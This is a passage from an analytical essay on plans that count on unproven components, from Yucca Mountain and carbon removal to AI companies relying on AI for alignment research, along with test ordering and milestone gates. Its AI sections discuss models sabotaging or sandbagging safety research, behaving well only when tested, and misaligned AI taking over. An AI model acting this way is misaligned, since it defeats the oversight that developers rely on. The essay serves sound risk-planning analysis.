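NRC staff finished their review in January 2015. Their *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes* found that the application met the requirements, except those on ownership of land and water rights. An earlier volume had counted the drip shields along with the mountain's geology, as the Pahrump Valley Times noted in *Report gives Yucca positive review, stops short of full endorsement*.

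The best defence of the staff's finding is that the licence came in stages. The department would have needed separate permission to build the repository, to receive waste and to close it. Until closure, operators had to be able to retrieve the waste. The staff also wanted 60 days' notice of any change to the programme for monitoring and maintaining the tunnels, partly because installing the shields depended on that programme. If the shields proved impossible in 2117, the NRC could refuse to let the department close the repository.

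Retrieval was the fallback, but much of what could prevent the shields from being installed could also prevent the waste from being retrieved. Both needed passable tunnels, remote-controlled machinery and a Congress willing to pay, and by the time either was needed, 77,000 tons of waste would be underground. The project never got that far. Congress stopped funding the licensing process, which had been suspended for 11 years when Nevada asked the NRC to end it, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada takes shot to end Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Yucca license process*.

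### Carbon removal in climate scenarios

Climate planners have also counted on results before achieving them, on a much larger scale. They use computer models of the economy, energy and climate to look for the cheapest way to stay below a temperature limit. In many of the resulting scenarios, people remove billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year later this century. The usual method in these scenarios is to grow crops, burn them in power stations, capture the carbon dioxide and store it underground.

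In *The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016), the climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters objected that nobody had shown this to work at anything near the required scale. The crops alone would typically need one to two times the area of India. They called reliance on such technologies "an unjust and high-stakes gamble", because if the technologies failed, later generations would be left with warming they could not prevent.

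The models tend to schedule expensive work, such as removal, for late in the plan, partly because they discount future costs. At 5 per cent a year, a common rate, spending $200 in 50 years' time counts as only about $17 today (200 ÷ 1.05⁵⁰). The models also treat the technology as available when it is needed.

Suppose the world can emit 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and stay below its warming limit. If planners count on removing 200 billion tonnes later, they can allow emissions of 700 billion. If the removal never happens, it will be too late to make the emissions cuts that the planned removal was meant to replace, and the world will exceed its budget by 200 billion tonnes. That adds roughly 0.09°C of warming, based on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes.

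Klaus Lackner and colleagues replied in *The Promise of Negative Emissions* (2016) that this description would sideline technologies the world might badly need. That is a good argument for developing them, but Anderson and Peters had already accepted research and possible deployment. Their rule was only that governments should plan emission cuts on the premise that removal will not work at scale. The rule is demanding because it requires faster cuts now, and it may leave no feasible plan for the strictest temperature limits. A government in that position could still admit that its target depends on an unproven component.

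Deployment so far supports the sceptics. The 2024 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, an assessment by an international group of researchers, estimated that people remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, almost all of it through forests and other conventional uses of land. Newer methods, including burning crops and capturing the carbon, removed about 1.3 million tonnes, less than a thousandth of the total.

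It is harder to show that the promise of carbon removal delays emission cuts. In a 2017 experiment by Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, Americans who read about carbon removal tended to see climate change as less of a threat, which weakened their support for cutting emissions. The effect was indirect, and a survey of the public is weak evidence about how governments behave. Planners can see the substitution inside the models much more clearly by running them again without removal.

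### Leaving alignment research to future AI

OpenAI made the most explicit version of this bet in AI safety. In July 2023 it announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. It would first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run many copies of it to do most of the remaining work. The team planned to develop training methods that could scale, check the resulting model, and test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models to see if its methods detected them.

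A serious argument for this is that people may not need to know how to align a superintelligence if they can align something much weaker that will help them find out. Bowman, whose second chapter relies on the same idea, argues that alignment need not be perfect at that stage, because developers would not yet trust AI with the highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch misbehaviour before it became a global catastrophe. Researchers would also be able to study models much closer to the ones they were worried about. The idea has become common. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith also emphasises automated alignment research when he describes how people might solve the problem.

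Yudkowsky has long argued against relying on AI to solve alignment, because he thinks an AI able to do so would already be dangerous and people could not reliably tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Anthropic warned of a similar danger on its Alignment Science Blog in 2025. If its models are inclined to sabotage safety research or hold back their best work, the company will at best be unable to use its best tools, and at worst trust them and miss the damage. Ideally, researchers would understand alignment well enough beforehand to know whether a model was safe to use. According to the post, they are unlikely to reach that understanding in time, and even less likely to know if they have.

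OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left and less than a year into its four-year plan. By late 2026 AI systems were doing a substantial part of the research at leading AI companies, so the idea of an automated researcher no longer looks far-fetched. But nobody has demonstrated one whose conclusions about alignment people can safely accept without checking. It is much easier to show that a system speeds up research than to show that its conclusions can be trusted, and faster research helps developers build more powerful models whether or not the alignment work is sound.

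Whether the plan treats future safeguards as if they already worked depends on what developers do in the meantime. Bowman writes that adequate safeguards for broadly superhuman AI, if they exist, will probably exist only because AI greatly accelerated safety research. He also says staying close to the frontier of AI development is perhaps Anthropic's top priority in the first chapter, subject to safety constraints that could be very demanding. The plan is conditional if the company would really stop when the safeguards were missing, but if competition or money would keep it going, it is already taking risks based on research that nobody has done.

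### RAND's remedy

At the end of the Cold War, US Army planners could no longer extrapolate the future from current trends. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) described a method that the research institute RAND had developed for them. Planners using it start with an existing plan and look for the assumptions it depends on, including unwritten ones.

An assumption is worth tracking if its failure would force a significant change in the plan. James Dewar's later book of the same name calls such an assumption "load-bearing". In a draft Army concept for future warfare, Dewar and his colleagues found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. One was that American long-range weapons would be effective, and the concept was in serious trouble without it. Another was that the Army would fight alongside other countries' forces, which mattered a great deal to the Army but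 was not load-bearing, because the Army would operate the same way without them.

Planners then ask which load-bearing assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them fail within the period the plan covers. Experts tend to predict what will happen instead, so the RAND team asked them to imagine waking after 30 years and having to work out what the Army now did. They could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, and the questions they chose showed which changes they thought could matter.

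Planners define signposts for each vulnerable assumption. These are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that the assumption is getting weaker or stronger. The oil company Shell, for example, was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic that depended on high prices. Prices could collapse if Western Europe dropped its informal limit of 35 per cent on the Soviet share of its oil and gas markets. Shell's planners worked out what a Soviet opening to the West would look like and who might lead it, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

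The remaining steps produce shaping actions, which try to keep an assumption true (or to make it fail, if its failure would be welcome), and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Dewar's later *Assumption-Based Planning* gives the example of someone with an unreliable car and a dinner reservation. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, while arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. To find hedging actions, planners rethink the plan as though the assumption had already failed. This is the reverse of assumed-success planning, and Nevada was asking for it when it wanted a dose calculation without the drip shields.

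The same method can apply to the plan for AI to do alignment research. Several of the actions below come from Bowman's checklist or the comments on it, although he does not arrange them this way. The signposts are illustrative.

| Load-bearing assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| There will be enough time between AI that can do research and AI far beyond human ability | AI-assisted research speeds up progress beyond a stated limit | Agree to delay the most capable systems | Prepare the company to survive a long pause |
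| AI researchers will not sabotage the work | Investigators catch a model weakening or hiding results | Improve oversight during training | Build safeguards that hold even if the model is trying to cause harm |
| People can tell good alignment research from bad | Expert reviewers miss more than a set share of planted errors | Develop better ways to check the work | Rely only on results that people can test for themselves |

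Any of the three assumptions could fail. Bowman warns that the second chapter could end abruptly, before developers have finished its work. The commenter who asked for research bets wanted a delay of perhaps five years or more before anyone built wildly superhuman AI, which would make the assumption about time safer.

Sabotage is the hardest to monitor. Dewar and his colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake, and mention an enemy who sends false messages. A misaligned model that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over, so a long record of good behaviour would be a poor signpost. Planting errors for human reviewers to find is better, because the experimenters know the right answers and the result depends less on the model's honesty. It would still not show that reviewers could catch kinds of error that nobody had thought to plant.

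Bowman's checklist has strong hedges against failure. Besides pausing, he wants developers to help governments strengthen outside defences, such as the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, in case safeguards fail somewhere. He also wants a separate team to challenge each safety claim before the company relies on it. But the checklist doesn't give a result or date at which developers would conclude that AI was not going to solve alignment in time. Anthropic's safety policy, as he describes it, would require a pause if the company could not show that it had controlled the risks of a particular model. That requirement is useful, but it applies late, when the company has already trained the model and has a business that depends on releasing it.

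Dewar and his colleagues say that assumption-based planning works best on mature plans, because a tentative plan, or one without limits on resources, is less likely to reveal the difficult trade-offs. Many plans for AI safety are not mature. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, complains that most are lists of goals or vague principles, and asks planners to say who does what and what happens when parts of the plan fail.

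There is also little evidence on how many failures the method prevents. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 appeared to assume continued economic growth. His team pointed this out and the head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished. Dewar concludes only that the company, though not entirely prepared, was not entirely surprised. When a list of assumptions grows too long, he and his colleagues rank them roughly by importance multiplied by the probability of failure. The planners have to estimate that probability themselves, and they may have very little to base it on for a component nobody has built.

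## The odds of the whole chain, and which part to test first

Even rough probabilities can help planners decide where to put a backup and what to test first. Suppose a port city plans a storm-surge protection programme with four components. Sensors out at sea (A) will measure the water, a radio link (B) will carry their readings ashore, a forecasting program (C) will predict the height of the surge an hour ahead, and an inflatable barrier (D) will close the harbour mouth. Nobody has built an inflatable barrier this large. The city's engineers put the chance of success at 0.9 for the sensors, 0.8 for the link, 0.7 for the forecasts and 0.5 for the barrier.

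The programme protects the city only if all four components work. If they are independent, meaning that the success or failure of one is no evidence about the others, the chance that all four work is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.252. The programme therefore has about a three in four chance of failing, even though each component is at least as likely to work as to fail.

The product also shows where an improvement would help most. Raising the barrier's chance from 0.5 to 0.6 would lift the programme's chance to 0.302, while raising the sensors' chance by the same amount, from 0.9 to 1, would lift it only to 0.28.

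De Reyck and Leus (2008), in *R&D project scheduling when activities may fail*, observed that work on project scheduling had typically ignored this uncertainty and produced plans only for the case where the project succeeds. Such a plan for the port city would describe in detail an outcome that has a one in four chance of happening.

### Backups and shared causes

The city could develop a second barrier, a row of steel gates, in case the inflatable one fails. If the gates also have a 0.5 chance of working, independent of the first design, both will fail one time in four. The chance of a working barrier rises to 0.75, and the programme's chance rises to 0.378. A backup for the sensors with the same 0.5 chance would raise the programme's chance only to 0.266, because the sensors will probably work without it.

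But two barriers in the same harbour are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the seabed is too soft to anchor either barrier. On a firm seabed, each design works three times in four, independently of the other. Each design alone still has a 0.5 chance of working (2/3 × 3/4). But if the inflatable barrier fails, there is a two-in-three chance that the seabed is too soft, in which case the gates will fail too. The gates therefore work in only a quarter of the cases where the inflatable barrier fails (1/3 × 3/4). The programme's chance of success is 0.315, so the shared cause has removed half the benefit of the backup.

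Adding more barrier designs would not help much, because even with a hundred of them the chance of a working barrier could not exceed the two-in-three chance of a firm seabed. That limits the whole programme's chance of success to 0.336. The city would do better with a less promising backup that does not need a firm seabed. If raising the quays had only a 0.3 chance of doing the barrier's job, but that chance was independent of the barrier's, the programme's chance would reach 0.328. A backup is useful to the extent that it works when the first choice has failed, and by this measure Ariane 5's second reference unit was useless.

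Shared causes have the opposite effect on components that must all work. If one contractor builds all four and the contractor's skill decides most of the results, the components will tend to succeed or fail together. The programme's chance of success could then be as high as 0.5, the chance of its weakest component. It could also be zero if the failures rarely coincided, because the four chances of failure add up to 1.1, which is enough to cover every case. The four estimates alone therefore allow any chance from 0 to 0.5, and the figure of 0.252 also assumes that the components succeed or fail independently.

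### Nelson on parallel development

A programme can develop its alternatives one after another or all at once. Richard Nelson, an economist working on US Air Force research policy at RAND, studied this choice in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). He concluded that parallel projects made most sense when the technical advance was large, nobody could be confident which approach was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

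His 1961 paper has a numerical example, which Scherer (2011) reworked in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft and has several possible designs. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 0.4 chance that the design is good, in which case completing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor, and the Air Force can still complete it, but this takes $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can also build several prototypes at once and continue with a good one if there is one.

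Nelson compared building one prototype with building two to five in parallel. Scherer pointed out that Nelson had left out a cheaper option, which was to build one prototype and try another only if the first was poor. The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month until completion, Nelson's assumed cost of delay.

| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay ($ million) |
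|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90 | 58 | 148 |
| Two at once | 88 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Building two prototypes costs less overall than building one. The second adds $10 million but saves an average of $12 million in later development, because it lowers the chance of being left with a poor design from 0.6 to 0.36. Once the cost of delay is included, building three prototypes at once is the best plan. Trying designs in turn has the lowest development cost, but it is the best plan in the table only if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million.

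Scherer also thought Nelson's fixed monthly charge was too crude. A late project loses the benefits it would have produced during the delay, so the more valuable the result, the more approaches are worth pursuing at once. For a safety programme, the loss is the harm that may happen while people are still unprotected, which could far exceed the cost of some redundant prototypes.

A sponsor can usually start some projects first and add more only if those fail. In a 1966 calculation, Scherer assumed that each project had a 0.05 chance of success and that the sponsor wanted a 0.95 chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest plan was to start 6 projects in the first period and, as long as every project so far had failed, to start 7, 8, 10, 12 and finally 17 more in the following periods. In later calculations, he found that spreading the trials over two periods instead of one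 raised profits substantially, while a third or fourth period added little.

The atomic bomb is the most famous case of parallel development. The US authorities at first supported five ways of producing the material for it, and in May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million. They took four into production. According to Scherer, the favourites changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 centrifugal separation was one of the two most promising methods, but it proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its production plant the following November. If they had backed only that method, they would have lost most of a year. The case shows how poor early rankings can be, but a famous success is weak evidence for a general policy, and Scherer knew of no systematic evidence on how widely organisations use parallel development.

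Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, noted that besides providing insurance, parallel work can give managers better information and keep their options open. It is better to run projects one after another if a failed project teaches the next team something, but teams that can help each other while they work gain from running in parallel.

Nelson calculated all of these figures on the assumption that the prototypes succeed or fail independently. Scherer warned that one organisation running several trials may favour the same broad technical approach in all of them. This is a reason for the port city to give the second barrier to engineers who do not share the first team's assumptions about the seabed.

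### The dispute over multiplying stages

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people should not estimate the chance of an outcome by multiplying the chances of its stages. He calls the usual mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on the Alignment Forum, describes his main example. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied that he had no more than a 25 per cent chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at 75 per cent.

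The most important of Yudkowsky's three complaints is that people fail to use conditional probabilities. The probability for stage five should assume that Trump has already passed the first four, and if he has, he is probably a stronger candidate than Silver believed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a one-in-five chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage, and that otherwise he was a weak one, with a 40 per cent chance. His chance of passing the first stage is then 50 per cent, which matches Silver's figure. But his chance of passing all six is about 11 per cent, whereas multiplying six 50 per cent chances together gives 1.6 per cent. Once he has passed four, his chance of passing the other two is 72 per cent, close to what the markets said. The candidate's strength is a shared cause, like the contractor's skill in the port city.

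Yudkowsky also complains that people forget alternative routes, and so treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. His third complaint is that people like to give middling probabilities, so anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by listing enough stages. For example, a sceptic could divide the city's barrier into five steps (fabric, pumps, anchors, hinges and controls) and give each a generous-sounding 0.8. The barrier's chance would fall from 0.5 to 0.33 and the programme's from 0.252 to 0.165, without any new evidence about barriers. The five steps would need an average chance of about 0.87 each to match the original 0.5.

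Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, that is, that future technology could revive people frozen after death. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on everything before it having gone right, and that he saw no significant alternative route to revival. He said he was not a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up. He admitted that it is hard to imagine a string of successes and fully absorb what they would imply. His first version also had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75 per cent chance of failure.

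Kaufman defends the method on the general grounds that breaking a large, uncertain question into steps makes people think about each one and protects them from the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long things take and how much can go wrong. He mentions that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of people who get through each step of a purchase, with fairly good results. This example suits the method a little better than most, because a shop can measure what share of the people who fill a basket go on to pay. That figure is already conditional, since the shop counts only people who reached that step. Silver had no such count for candidates like Trump, and planners have none for an unprecedented barrier.

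More recently, a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligent AI, and estimated a 2.6 per cent chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone. He multiplied the chances that people build superintelligent AI (90 per cent), that ordinary training fails to align it (30 per cent), that better methods fail too (30 per cent), that nobody notices in time and shuts it down (40 per cent), and that it is capable of taking over (80 per cent). He argued that he had avoided the multiple-stage fallacy by conditioning each step on the earlier ones. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake when they find a long story convincing and forget to multiply at all.

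Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered that calling a probability conditional does not make it conditional. Harms thought the five steps left out other routes to disaster, such as a gradual loss of human control. He also objected to using a vague "outside view" for steps far into a specific imagined future. If someone assumes a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99 sounds reasonable, they get a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over the century. Dividing a question into stages can therefore make a danger look larger or smaller, depending on whether the stages are steps to survival or to disaster.

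In the Bulldog's estimate, ordinary training, better methods and a timely shutdown back each other up, because disaster requires all three to fail. It is doubtful that they fail independently, since, like two barriers on one seabed, they could share a cause of failure. If ordinary training fails because human values are very hard to teach to a machine, better methods may well fail too. If the chance of better methods failing in that case were 60 per cent instead of 30, his estimate would double to 5.2 per cent. He may have allowed for this already, but a reader cannot tell from the number.

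Backups can also make planners too optimistic. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this error as the opposite of Yudkowsky's multiple stage fallacy. If ten independent backups each have a 0.2 chance of working, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one works. Someone who wants a programme to look safe can keep adding backups, just as a sceptic can keep adding stages to make it look unlikely to succeed.

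Multiplying the probabilities is correct if every stage is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. It is also a good way to estimate when each stage has its own evidence, such as test records or counts from similar cases. Yudkowsky's warning applies most strongly when one hidden fact affects most of the stages, there are several routes to the outcome, and the numbers come from intuition. His advice to abandon the method goes too far for engineering programmes, in which every component often must work and engineers can test many of them separately. The port city's planners could reasonably multiply the chances that the sensors and the radio link will work, since both have records elsewhere. They should also estimate the whole programme's chances directly, from how often comparable programmes have succeeded. If that estimate is 0.6 and the product is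 0.25, they have probably missed a shared cause or included a stage they don't need.

### The order of tests

Before building anything, the city can test the components one at a time and stop as soon as one fails. The tests cost $3 million for the sensors, $2 million for the link, $6 million for the forecasts and $20 million for the barrier. We assume for now that every test is accurate and that one failure ends the programme. The order of testing then doesn't change the chance of success, which remains 0.252, but only how much the city spends before it learns that the programme will fail.

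Ünlüyurt (2004), in *Sequential testing of complex systems*, reviewed the research on problems like this, which come up in manufacturing, telecommunications and computing. The solution for a simple chain is much older. Leus and De Reyck (2008), in *Ordonnancement de projets avec échec des activités*, the slides of a talk in Toulouse, credit it to a paper by Mitten from 1960. Planners should divide the cost of each test by the chance that the component fails it, and begin with the lowest result. (The slides have the order the wrong way round, apparently by a slip. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, a follow-up to his earlier review, has it right.)

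The proof only requires swapping two neighbouring tests. Let test 1 cost c₁ and have a chance of failure q₁, and let test 2 cost c₂ and have a chance of failure q₂. If test 1 comes first, the city pays c₁, and it pays c₂ only if the first component passes. The expected cost of the pair is

c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂.

In the other order it is

c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁.

The swap has no effect on the earlier tests. It has none on the later ones either, because the city reaches them only if both components pass, whichever it tests first. So test 1 should come first if

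c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂ < c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁.

Subtracting c₁ + c₂ from both sides leaves −q₁c₂ < −q₂c₁, which is the same as q₂c₁ < q₁c₂. Dividing by q₁q₂ gives

c₁/q₁ < c₂/q₂.

Any sequence that breaks this rule has two adjacent tests in the wrong order, and swapping them makes the sequence cheaper. Repeating such swaps eventually puts all the tests in rising order of cost divided by chance of failure, so no other order can be cheaper. This ratio is the average amount the city would pay per failure found if it ran the same test on many similar components.

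| Component | Cost of test ($ million) | Chance of failure | Cost ÷ chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, radio link | 2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| C, forecasts | 6 | 0.3 | 20 |
| A, sensors | 3 | 0.1 | 30 |
| D, barrier | 20 | 0.5 | 40 |

The best order is therefore B, C, A, D. The city always pays $2 million to test the link. It pays for the forecast test only if the link passes, for the sensor test only if both pass, and for the barrier test only if all three do:

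2 + 0.8 × 6 + 0.56 × 3 + 0.504 × 20 = 18.56.

Many people would start with the component most likely to fail, since the rest are useless without it. That order (D, C, B, A) has an expected cost of

20 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.28 × 3 = 24.54,

almost a third more. The trouble is that the barrier test is so expensive. If all four tests cost the same, the rule would indeed put the most doubtful component first.

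The city can often get the best of both by finding a cheap test for the doubtful part. Suppose engineers can install a single panel of the barrier for $2 million, and that this prototype test exposes half of the barriers that would fail, while a sound design always passes. It has a 0.25 chance of ending the programme and a ratio of 8, lower than any of the others, so it goes first. The city then reaches the remaining tests only three times in four, and the expected cost falls to

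2 + 0.75 × 18.56 = 15.92.

If the panel passes, the barrier's chance of success rises from one in two to two in three. The full test is still necessary and comes last. Even a much weaker prototype test would be worth considering, since it would roughly break even if it caught only one bad barrier in five. This is the best argument for the early prototypes that critics of Safeguarded AI asked for.

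The rule is slightly different for backups, where the city needs only one of several alternatives to work. A success ends the search, so the city should test the alternatives in rising order of cost divided by the chance of success. In *Project scheduling with modular project completion on a bottleneck resource*, Coolen, Wei and colleagues studied projects that combine the two situations. Every module must succeed, but a module may contain several alternatives and needs only one of them to work.

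In the port city, the two barriers would form one module. If the city skips the single-panel test and a full test of the steel gates also costs $20 million, the module still comes last in the testing order, and the expected cost of testing rises from $18.56 million to $23.6 million. Each extra percentage point in the programme's chance of success costs about $0.4 million if the gates are independent of the first barrier, and $0.8 million if both depend on the same seabed. The original programme spent about $0.74 million on testing for each percentage point of its 25.2 per cent chance. In this example, an independent backup is therefore much better value than the original programme, while one that shares the first barrier's main weakness is slightly worse value. The city might still want the second kind if a surge would do enough damage.

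### Linked tests, time and repair

The rule assumes that each test provides information about only one component. When components share a possible cause of failure, it can be better to investigate that cause directly. Suppose a survey of the seabed costs $1 million and shows for certain whether it is firm enough. There is a one-in-three chance that the survey will rule out both barriers, so its ratio is 3 and it should come first. In the programme with two barriers, it would cut the expected cost of testing from $23.6 million to about $15.1 million. Planners working only from a list of the programme's components would miss this test, because the seabed isn't one of them.

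Links between tests also make the best order much harder to find. Ünlüyurt reports that when results can depend on each other in arbitrary ways, finding the best order is NP-complete even for a simple chain, which means that nobody knows a method that finds it quickly in every case. One quick method guarantees an expected cost of at most four times the minimum. Planners with a handful of components can have a computer compare all the orders, so their main difficulty will be estimating the links.

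Some tests also have to wait for others. If the forecasting program needs real data from the sensors, the city has to test A before C. The best order becomes B, A, C, D, and the expected cost rises only from $18.56 million to $18.8 million. It may also be cheaper to run several tests together, for example because they need the same ship. Ünlüyurt's review covers both complications, along with tests that sometimes give the wrong answer.

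Time makes a bigger difference. Leus and De Reyck showed that doing one activity at a time is an optimal schedule for this kind of project if money is worth the same whenever it is paid or received and the deadline allows enough time to do everything in turn. Drug development usually meets neither condition. In their example, a biotech company in Cambridge, England, had a drug project with an estimated 16.2 per cent chance of success. With future money discounted at 1 per cent a month, running the activities one after another gave the project an expected value of about £10 million. Overlapping them, with each starting as late as possible without delaying the finish, gave about £13 million. In the best schedule, some activities waited for the results of others, and the expected value was about £16 million.

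Suppose the barrier test takes three years, because it needs several winters of storms, and the other three tests take six months each. Testing in the cheapest order takes four and a half years. Starting the barrier test at once and running the others in turn alongside it takes three. If the city has to pay the full $20 million for the barrier test in advance, the early start adds $9.92 million to the expected cost, because there is a 0.496 chance that another component fails and makes the barrier test unnecessary. The 18 months saved bring protection forward only if the programme succeeds, which happens about one time in four. The early start is therefore worth the money if 18 months of protection are worth more than about $39 million.

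Starting early costs much less if the city can stop paying partway through. If the city spreads the $20 million evenly over the three years and cancels the rest as soon as another component fails, the early start adds only $2.83 million, and 18 months of protection need to be worth just over $11 million to justify it. The right to cancel may be worth more to the city than a small discount from the firm that runs the test.

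The rule also assumes that the city would give up on protection if the first barrier failed. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, by Sampath Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, adds the possibility of reworking a manufactured item that fails inspection. A safety programme would usually try to repair its barrier too, or develop another one. The need to allow time for this is the best reason to start early on a slow and doubtful component. If the barrier fails in year three, the city has a year and a half more to repair it than under the cheapest order. The early result also helps the other teams if their designs depend on the barrier, for instance if a slower barrier would require forecasts two hours ahead.

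A fixed deadline can simplify the choice by ruling out the cheapest order of tests. If the city's old sea wall had only four years left, that order would finish six months too late. The city would have to begin the barrier test immediately, although that test has the worst ratio of the four. It could still install the single panel in the first few weeks and stop the larger test if the panel failed.

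## Milestone tests and what passing one shows

The port city's single-panel test would pass half of the barriers that were going to fail. Most tests of unproven components have a weakness like this, so planners need to decide beforehand which result will count as success and what a success will allow them to do.

A milestone test is set in advance, with a pass mark that a component or stage must meet by a stated point. For example, the city could require the panel to hold back three metres of water for 24 hours by 1 March. A gate is a decision point at which the programme may not go on unless the component passes such a test. The city has a gate if nobody may order the full barrier until the panel passes. A stop rule ends or redirects the work when a result specified in advance occurs. The city has a stop rule if the money goes to raising the quays as soon as two panels burst. Without a stop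 rule, engineers could go on repairing and retesting the panel for years.

A gate needs a pass mark that nobody can adjust after seeing the result. If the panel starts to leak after 20 hours, somebody will say that few surges last that long. They may be right, but they would probably have said the same if it had started to leak after 15 hours.

The evidence also has to come from conditions like those of use. The tests of Ariane 5's reference unit left out the rocket's trajectory. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that tests of AI models can have a similar flaw. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, describes the paper's example of a test that counts how often a model refuses to discuss suicide. A model that refused every question would score high but fail people in a crisis. Anthropic also warned that people tend to extract harmful information by escalating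 gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may provide that information by the fifth. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the company wants tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

Somebody who does not gain from a pass should judge the result. This rules out the barrier's manufacturer and probably the official who promised the mayor a barrier. Finally, failing must have a consequence, such as losing permission to build. Managers under pressure sometimes waive the requirement to pass, and this is easier if nobody has written down what happens after a failure.

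### How far a pass should raise confidence

Suppose a component has a 0.5 chance of working. Working components pass a milestone test 95 per cent of the time, and faulty ones pass 30 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 such components, 475 of the 500 that work pass, as do 150 of the 500 that are faulty. So 475 of the 625 that pass work, and a pass raises confidence that a component works from 0.5 to only 0.76. A failure is much more informative, because only 25 of the 375 components that fail work, which lowers confidence to 0.07.

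In general, if p is the chance that the component works before the test, s is the pass rate of working components and f is the pass rate of faulty ones, the chance that a component works after passing is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The table changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|
| Original test | 0.76 |
| Working components always pass | 0.77 |
| Faulty components pass 15 per cent of the time | 0.86 |
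| Faulty components pass 5 per cent of the time | 0.95 |
| The component had only a 0.2 chance of working | 0.44 |
| The component also passes a second, independent test | 0.91 |
| The component may have three attempts, with no repairs between them | 0.60 |

A pass becomes much stronger evidence if faulty components are made less likely to pass, but only slightly stronger if good components are made more likely to pass. A component that started with a 0.2 chance of being sound is still more likely than not to be faulty after it passes, which matters when the component is the first of its kind. Repeated attempts are a problem because a faulty component has a 66 per cent chance of passing at least once in three tries. A second test helps only if it can catch faults that the first one missed. If both tests miss the same faults, confidence stays at 0.76.

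The confidence planners need depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose relying on a faulty barrier would be nine times as bad as holding back a good one. If p is the probability that the barrier works, the expected loss is 9(1 − p) from going ahead and p from holding back, so the city should go ahead only if p is above 0.9. One pass on the original test would not be enough, but two independent passes would be just enough. Planners can do this calculation before they pay for the test. If even a pass would not give them enough confidence, they should design a better test.

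The pass rate of faulty components is hard to find, particularly when nobody has built the component before. Engineers can estimate it by making some deliberately faulty versions and counting how many pass the test. AI researchers do something similar with "model organisms", which are models they have trained to misbehave in a known way. As with errors planted for human reviewers, the estimate covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

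### Cost growth in weapon programmes

The best-known evidence for gates comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The GAO has long argued that the Pentagon should not start developing a weapon until its critical technologies are mature. Its usual standard is technology readiness level (TRL) 7, which means a prototype has worked in an operational environment.

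GAO's 2006 assessment covered 52 weapon programmes. Development costs had grown by an average of 4.8 per cent over the first full estimate in programmes that started with mature technologies, and by 34.9 per cent in those that started with immature ones. In the 2007 edition, which covered 62 programmes, the figures were 2.6 and 32.3 per cent. In the late 2010s GAO examined a wider set of practices, including early design reviews, and again found better results in programmes that had settled more before commitment.

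The difference is large, but nobody randomly assigned these programmes to start early or late. More ambitious weapons are more likely to begin with immature technology, and also more likely to run into other trouble, such as difficult software or changing requirements. A new stealth aircraft would still be harder to build than a truck, even if the programme waited for its technology to mature.

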